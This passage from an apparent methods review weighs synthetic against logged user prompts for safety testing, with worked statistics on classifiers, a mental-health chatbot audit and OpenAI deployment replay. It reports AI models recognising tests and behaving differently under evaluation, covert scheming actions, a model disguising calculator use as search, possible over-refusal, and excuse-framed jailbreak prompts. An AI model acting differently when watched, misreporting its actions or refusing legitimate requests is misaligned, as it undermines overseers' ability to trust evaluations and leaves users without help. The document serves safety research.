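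The averages were very close. Vicuna, an older open model, had the largest gap, with 4.101 harmful responses per original post and 4.005 per rewrite. The difference of 0.096 is about 1 percentage point as a share of the nine responses. Originals drew more harmful responses than rewrites from five models and fewer from three, and the averages for Llama 2 were equal. The team concludes that there were "no significant differences" and that using synthetic data was proper, but it reports no statistical test, p-value or confidence interval.

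How much 184 pairs can exclude depends on how much the two versions of a post differ in their results. If s is the standard deviation of that difference, the 90% interval extends

1.645 × s / √184 ≈ 0.12 × s

on either side of the observed gap. With s at 2 responses, Vicuna's interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.34, which excludes a gap of more than about 4 percentage points. With s at 4, the upper end would be 0.58, or 6.5 points. The result would pass a margin of 5 points in the first case and fail it in the second, and the published averages don't reveal which is closer to the truth. Publishing the 184 differences for each model would settle it.

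The data rule out much less for a single kind of harm. If 20 of the pairs contained threats, the interval for those pairs would extend about 8 points either way when s is 2. Rewriting could make threats noticeably milder and insults noticeably harsher without changing the overall average.

The 16 discarded pairs also matter, because these are the ones in which rewriting changed the text enough for the classifier to stop flagging it. Suppose the originals in these pairs would have drawn three more harmful responses each than the rewrites. Putting them back would raise Vicuna's gap from 0.096 to

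(184 × 0.096 + 16 × 3) / 200 ≈ 0.33,

more than three times as large. The true effect could be smaller, since a text that the classifier passes can still be harmful. But the same classifier also judged the models' responses, so a rewrite that it no longer flagged would probably have led to fewer flagged responses, especially in translation. Discarding these pairs made a close match more likely. It would have been better to report the results with and without them.

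The remaining pairs test only whether a model's wording has the same effect as a forum user's when the content is the same. They are fairly good evidence that it does, and that even the rates match. But the rewrites took their content from real posts, so the pairs don't test texts generated from scratch, for which a researcher also has to choose the content.

As a rough check, the results on real posts can be compared with those on the study's main set of 1,357 texts, which Chu and colleagues generated from scratch and gave to the same nine models. For seven models, the average number of harmful responses per real post was within 0.24 of the average per generated text. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 0.32 fewer per real post. Qwen3 had the largest gap, with 4.905 harmful responses per real post and 3.942 per generated text. This gap of nearly 11 percentage points is ten times the largest gap between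 posts and rewrites, and it changes the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful responses on the generated texts, slightly more than Qwen3, but Qwen3 clearly gave the most on the real posts.

This result shows that a set generated from scratch may not match real posts even when rewrites of those posts do. The two sets probably differ in topic, and the close match between posts and rewrites suggests that style isn't the cause. The real posts are also passages from a forum known for extreme content, not requests, so they don't show how models respond to what people ask chatbots to do.

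### Removing a source from a safety classifier

The only ablations here that involve logged user prompts come from safety classifiers, which label a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless and leave the answering to another model. An ablation removes one part of the training data and measures how much worse the result gets. The usual score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags):

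F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

WildGuard (2024) trained a classifier on a mixture of synthetic, human-written and logged prompts, then left out each source in turn. Without logged user prompts, F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of prompts that people sent to a chatbot. Leaving out synthetic prompts that made direct, undisguised requests lowered two other scores by 2.5 to 3.7 points.

Logged prompts therefore contributed something that the synthetic ones didn't, at least for recognising harm in other logged prompts. This is evidence against assuming that a classifier trained on synthetic prompts will work equally well on real ones. The synthetic prompts also contributed, so the ablation doesn't support using logs alone. An ablation is weaker evidence than a swap because it also shrinks the training set, and losing any 10,000 prompts might do some damage. Replacing the logged prompts with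 the same number of additional synthetic ones would have separated the two effects. The result is also two years old and comes from a single classifier, so the size of the drop may differ for current classifiers.

Roblox, a gaming platform, reported a much larger effect in the opposite direction for its 2025 guard model, which checks prompts and answers. Removing the synthetic data from training lowered F1 on the company's own benchmark from 79.6 to 20.3. At first sight, this suggests that synthetic data is far more valuable than anything else in the training mixture.

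The model trained without synthetic data scored only 20.3, probably because it missed most of what Roblox counts as a violation. A classifier that flagged every item would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to v, the share of items that are violations, so its F1 would be 2v / (1 + v). If Roblox calculated a single overall F1, flagging everything would beat 20.3 whenever violations made up more than about 11% of the benchmark.

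That could happen even if the model was good at recognising harm in general. A company's benchmark follows its own policy, and synthetic data is the easiest kind to tailor to that policy. For example, a platform with many young players may forbid asking another player for a phone number, which a public safety dataset would treat as harmless. If the model learned such rules mainly from the synthetic examples, removing them would make it fail on a benchmark built around the same rules. The 59-point drop would then measure how much the model needs to be taught the policy, and would provide little evidence about whether synthetic prompts resemble real ones. To separate the two, the company could replace the synthetic training data with logged prompts labelled under its own policy.

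Results for classifiers may not carry over to refusal training. A classifier has to learn what its policy prohibits, so it needs examples of every kind of violation. A chat model may already distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones and need only to learn to refuse the harmful ones. The hidden states that Zheng and colleagues examined suggest this, as does the finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a few hundred safety examples greatly reduce harmful answers. If so, removing logged prompts might harm refusal training less than it harmed WildGuard.

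In other ways, refusal training could be more sensitive than classifier training to where the prompts come from. Training a classifier doesn't change the chatbot it protects, and a developer who finds the classifier too strict can often raise the score at which it flags a prompt. Safety fine-tuning changes weights the model uses for everything else, so an accidental feature of the prompts can make the model less helpful, as may have happened with AdvBench's commands. A classifier also has to label each prompt harmful or harmless, whereas a chatbot asked which cleaning products are dangerous together can give a warning without giving instructions. A chatbot may therefore respond well to a prompt that a classifier gets wrong.

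### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What the team trained | What the team changed | Result | Substitution claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A safety instruction | Replaced synthetic harmful prompts with AdvBench | Compliance 1.6% with either; win rate 63.5% with synthetic prompts, 59.0% with AdvBench | Same direction, but AdvBench isn't user data |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-8B | Replaced half of the GPT-4-written safety data with other synthetic data | Accuracy 71.75% before; 72.00% with ordinary and 77.75% with targeted synthetic data | None, since all the safety data is synthetic |
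| Fang and colleagues | OLMo 2, in the direct comparison | Replaced the developer's prompts and answers with generated ones | Unsafe answers 0.60% with original data, 0.50% with generated data | Replacing a developer's data, not user prompts |
| Schaffelder and Gatt | Llama models | Replaced human answers with generated ones | Human answers raised harmfulness more | None, since the prompts stayed the same |
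| Chu and colleagues | Nothing | Replaced 4chan posts with rewrites | Largest gap 0.096 of nine responses | Same rate, for wording only |
| WildGuard | A safety classifier | Removed logged prompts or plain synthetic prompts | F1 on ToxicChat down 10.3 points without logged prompts; two other scores down 2.5 to 3.7 without synthetic ones | Evidence against equal performance, for classifiers only |
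| Roblox | A guard model | Removed synthetic data | F1 on its own benchmark down from 79.6 to 20.3 | Unclear, since the benchmark and the data may share a policy |

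## Comparing test prompts with deployed use

The last check compares a model's results on test prompts with what the deployed system does with its users. In a mixing test, the researcher chooses the prompts and runs the model alone, whereas in deployment users choose the prompts and the model is often part of a product with filters and warnings. The check matters most for the strongest substitution claim, that rates on synthetic prompts match rates on real ones.

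### From a test failure rate to failures in use

Suppose a model answers 20% of the harmful prompts in a test, when it should refuse them all, and 1 in 1,000 messages from its users is a harmful request. If the model fails equally often on the users' requests, the share of all messages that lead to a failure is

0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002,

or 200 failures per million messages. The test rate alone can't give this number. If one message in ten were harmful, the same 20% would mean 20,000 failures per million.

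The calculation also assumes that users' harmful requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts. Suppose half of the test prompts are plain and half are disguised as fiction or research, and the model fails on 5% of the plain ones and 35% of the disguised ones. If nine in ten harmful requests from users are plain, the failure rate on those requests is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%,

which means 80 failures per million messages instead of 200. This is the weighting that Yu and colleagues applied to topics, and it has the same limit: the failure rates still come from the test's own prompts.

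The failure rate per message doesn't show how many people get harmful help, because someone who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. It therefore makes sense to count failures per conversation or per user as well.

Harmless messages matter more in use than in most tests because they make up a much larger share of the total. If the model wrongly refuses 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless messages in each million, that is about 5,000 wrong refusals, 25 times the number of harmful answers. Suppose fine-tuning then halves the failure rate on harmful requests to 10% and raises refusals of harmless messages by 0.1 percentage points. This looks excellent in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but in use it prevents 100 harmful answers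 per million messages and adds about 1,000 wrong refusals. It may still be worthwhile if the harmful answers are dangerous enough.

### Finding rare harmful requests in a log

To measure the failure rate in use, a researcher first has to find the harmful requests. If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 10, too few for a reliable estimate. A classifier can speed up the search by flagging messages in the log for the researcher to read, but it finds mainly the obvious requests.

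Suppose a log of a million messages contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a classifier flags 5,000 messages, including 700 of the harmful requests. These 700 are openly harmful, and the model fails on 5% of them. It fails on 40% of the 300 that the classifier missed. The true failure rate is (35 + 120) / 1,000, or 15.5%, but a researcher who reads only flagged messages will report 5%.

Researchers can fix this by sampling messages from every level of the classifier's score and weighting the results. Suppose 45,000 of the unflagged messages have mid-range scores and contain 250 of the missed requests, while the other 950,000 contain 50.

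| Classifier score | Messages | People label | Harmful requests found | Each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 1,000 | 140 | 5 |
| Middling | 45,000 | 4,500 | 25 | 10 |
| Low | 950,000 | 9,500 | 0 or 1, typically | 100 |

People now label 15,000 messages instead of a million. The low-scoring messages still make the estimate uncertain, because a single harmful request found among them adds 100 to the estimated total. The researcher should report that uncertainty and keep the row for those messages. Labellers should see the earlier conversation but not the model's reply when they label a message, and should judge the reply separately.

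The classifier's threshold can matter as much as the choice of classifier. For *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 prompts that people had sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, and judged 7.1% of them toxic. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, detected only 2.7% of the toxic prompts at its recommended threshold of 0.7. The team had also used Perspective to reduce its labelling work, but at a threshold of about 0.04, which missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts in a trial.

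Detectors in 2023 did badly on these prompts partly because they had learnt from other kinds of text, such as social media posts. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts. ToxicChat also trained the same small model on different datasets. The model's F1 score was 42.7 after training on six earlier datasets combined and 72.1 after training on about 5,000 ToxicChat prompts. The best single dataset of the six, a collection of abusive conversations with older chatbots, gave 51.6, so data from a similar setting helped. WildGuard's ablation a year later supported the same conclusion. The 2023 scores don't indicate how well current classifiers do, but a researcher who uses one to search a log should still measure what it misses there.

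Some searches for model failures start from the conversation instead of the prompt. OpenAI used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This method helps find failures that annoy people, but it's a poor way to find failures to refuse, since a user who asked for something harmful and got it has no reason to be upset.

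### A mental-health chatbot and 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared published safety tests with real conversations for one deployed product, a mental-health support chatbot called Ash. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can direct a user to a crisis line. A separate classifier scans the user's messages for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. If a second model confirms the risk, Ash shows a banner with crisis resources.

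The team ran the conversational model without the classifier on four test sets, repeating the prompts 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the responses. One set has 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had rated by risk. Another has 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each followed by the excuse "This is for a presentation." The third has plainly unsafe requests, and the fourth has two long conversations in which the user tries to talk the model out of refusing.

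The team drew 10,000 real conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to research use. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. In the September batch, it flagged 576 conversations at least once. The product's classifier had already caught 300 of these, and two clinical psychologists read the other 276. They found real risk in 45, and Ash had given crisis resources in 42 of those. In December, the team counted a conversation as flagged only if at least three of the four judgements agreed. That left 224, of which the classifier had caught 156. The psychologists found risk in 35 of the remaining 68, and Ash had given crisis resources in all 35.

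This leaves three failures, all involving self-injury and none involving suicide. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm, again without a number, and the user later left a grateful comment. The paper describes the three as edge cases more than true misses, which is reasonable but also suits the company.

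| Data | What the team tested | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 suicide questions | Model alone | A direct answer | 11.27% |
| 10 self-harm prompts | Model alone | Harmful content | 0.4% |
| The same 10, after the excuse | Model alone | Harmful content | 10.0% |
| Self-harm jailbreak conversation | Model alone | Information about methods | 0.1% |
| 800 flagged real conversations | Whole product | Confirmed risk and no crisis resources | 0.38% |

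Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failure rates for suicide and self-injury were far higher on the tests than in deployment. That is true of the 11.27% and 10.0% test failure rates, but the plain self-harm prompts produced almost exactly the same rate as deployment, and the jailbreak conversation produced a lower one.

The 11.27% isn't really a failure rate either, because a direct answer is dangerous only for some questions, such as which suicide method is most lethal. Ash almost never directly answered questions that clinicians rated high or very high risk. Nearly half of its direct answers were to questions rated low or very low risk, such as how many people die by suicide each year. Ash answered only about 5% of the very low-risk questions directly, while three GPT-5 models answered all of them. A higher rate might well be better on those questions, and Ash's low rate could be a sign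 of over-refusal. The audit of real conversations checked only for missed risks, so it can't show whether Ash was also reluctant to answer users' low-risk questions.

The deployed rate depends on which conversations are in the denominator. The paper also gives it as 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%, but most of those conversations contained no sign of risk, so that figure mainly reflects how rare risk is. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 flagged conversations. Excluding those gives 3 in 536, or 0.56%, assuming that every conversation the classifier caught involved real risk. The closest estimate for the model alone is 3.75%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%, because the model failed in 3 of the 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed. Those conversations may be harder than average, given that the classifier missed them. All of these rates leave out any risk that the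 language-model judge didn't flag, which is why the team calls its estimate a lower bound.

Three things changed between the tests and the audit: the prompts, the parts of the system that were running, and the definition of failure. A reply that gave a crisis line along with dangerous details would fail the test and pass the audit. The gap between test and audit results therefore can't show how much artificial prompts distort findings. The team could isolate the effect of the prompts by running the model alone on the risky messages from the log and scoring the replies with the judge it used for the tests.

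The audit is better evidence of what researchers leave out when they write prompts. One user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting, then used only the code in later messages. The classifier missed these messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly. Tests made of single questions don't include messages like these, whose meaning depends on earlier ones.

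### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Replay lets researchers use real prompts without showing users an untested model's replies. The researcher takes a logged conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Across four GPT-5-series models, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with account identifiers removed.

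Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some are failures to refuse, such as helping with violent crime, while others have nothing to do with refusal, such as inventing a tool's results. After each release, the team graded real replies the same way and compared the rates.

It also compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison is therefore between hard real prompts and ordinary real prompts, with no synthetic prompts on either side. It still shows how far a deliberately difficult test can diverge from use. These are the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in four categories:

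| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |

For non-violent wrongdoing, the test suggests that the problem had disappeared, but the failure rate in deployed use hardly fell. For violent wrongdoing, the failure rates on the test and in deployed use moved in opposite directions. The rate in deployed use is the share of all replies that are failures, so it depends on both how often people make such requests and how often the model fails on them.

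When a rate in deployed use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. The hard prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as well as guessing. Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay's worst forecast, of how often a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked.

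The team registered its forecasts, revised them after GPT-5.4 came out but before looking at the outcomes, and afterwards corrected mistakes in the comparison figures. It reports these changes and says the final comparison with the hard prompts shouldn't count as confirmation. OpenAI was also assessing its own method, and outsiders can't repeat the main analysis because the data is private.

Researchers can run a version of this comparison with WildChat. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 63.9% of the time the replays correctly identified which of two models would do better. Old public logs are therefore a rough guide to current use, at least for OpenAI's chat models.

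To study safety fine-tuning, a researcher could also replay the same conversations with a model before and after the training, and do the same with the synthetic prompts. That would measure the source interaction with real prompts in their original context. The obstacle is again that harmful requests are rare. If one in 1,000 conversations contains such a request, a researcher would need about two million conversations to get 2,000 requests, which is roughly the number required for the equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

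### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a test misleading even if the prompts exactly match users' requests, because a model that thinks it is being tested may behave better, or just differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

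Models may be more likely to recognise artificial prompts as tests because these prompts have features that ordinary messages lack. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

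A model can recognize a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. The team found that GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning before answering in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. The rate was 1.2% in tests of whether the model cheats on tasks and 26.8% in tests for scheming, meaning covertly working against its instructions. It was zero in the coding and mathematics tests, although the model could identify nearly all of those as tests when asked.

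None of these tests consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse, so the figures don't show whether models recognise AdvBench or a set of matched pairs. They probably sometimes do, given the stock phrases and the years that some sets have been public. A researcher can check by giving the model harmful synthetic prompts and harmful logged prompts and asking it which are tests. If it can tell them apart, the researcher can then compare, within each source, how often it refuses the prompts it takes for tests and the prompts it takes for real. A difference would suggest that the model responds differently when it thinks it is being tested, but wouldn't prove it, because the prompts that look like tests may also be more openly harmful.

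Fine-tuning could change how well a model recognises tests. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming before acting, and covert actions in its tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might confound the result. Safety fine-tuning on synthetic prompts could similarly teach a model to refuse whatever looks like a safety test. Refusals would then rise much more on new synthetic prompts than on logged ones, which would appear in the results as an interaction between fine-tuning and prompt source.

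### Limits of comparing with logs

Logs contain what users tried with a particular product, and people may try other things when a model becomes more capable or gains new tools. Some harmful requests are also too rare to show up in logs. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. That chance is far too low for requests that could lead to mass casualties, so researchers have to write those prompts or have experts attack the model.

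Access to private conversations is mostly limited to developers, who therefore have the best evidence about failures in use and also the most to lose from it. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see these conversations. Evaluators have to rely on public logs like WildChat, whose users may not be typical, or on figures that the developer chooses to publish.

Observation alone can't identify which feature of a prompt caused a failure. If a model fails more often on long messages, the cause could be their length or the role-play and professional excuses that long messages often contain. Replay partly solves this problem. A researcher can delete only the excuse from a logged message and have the model answer both versions many times. If the model refuses far more often without the excuse, then the excuse lowered the refusal rate in that conversation. The edited message,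 however, is no longer exactly what a user sent.
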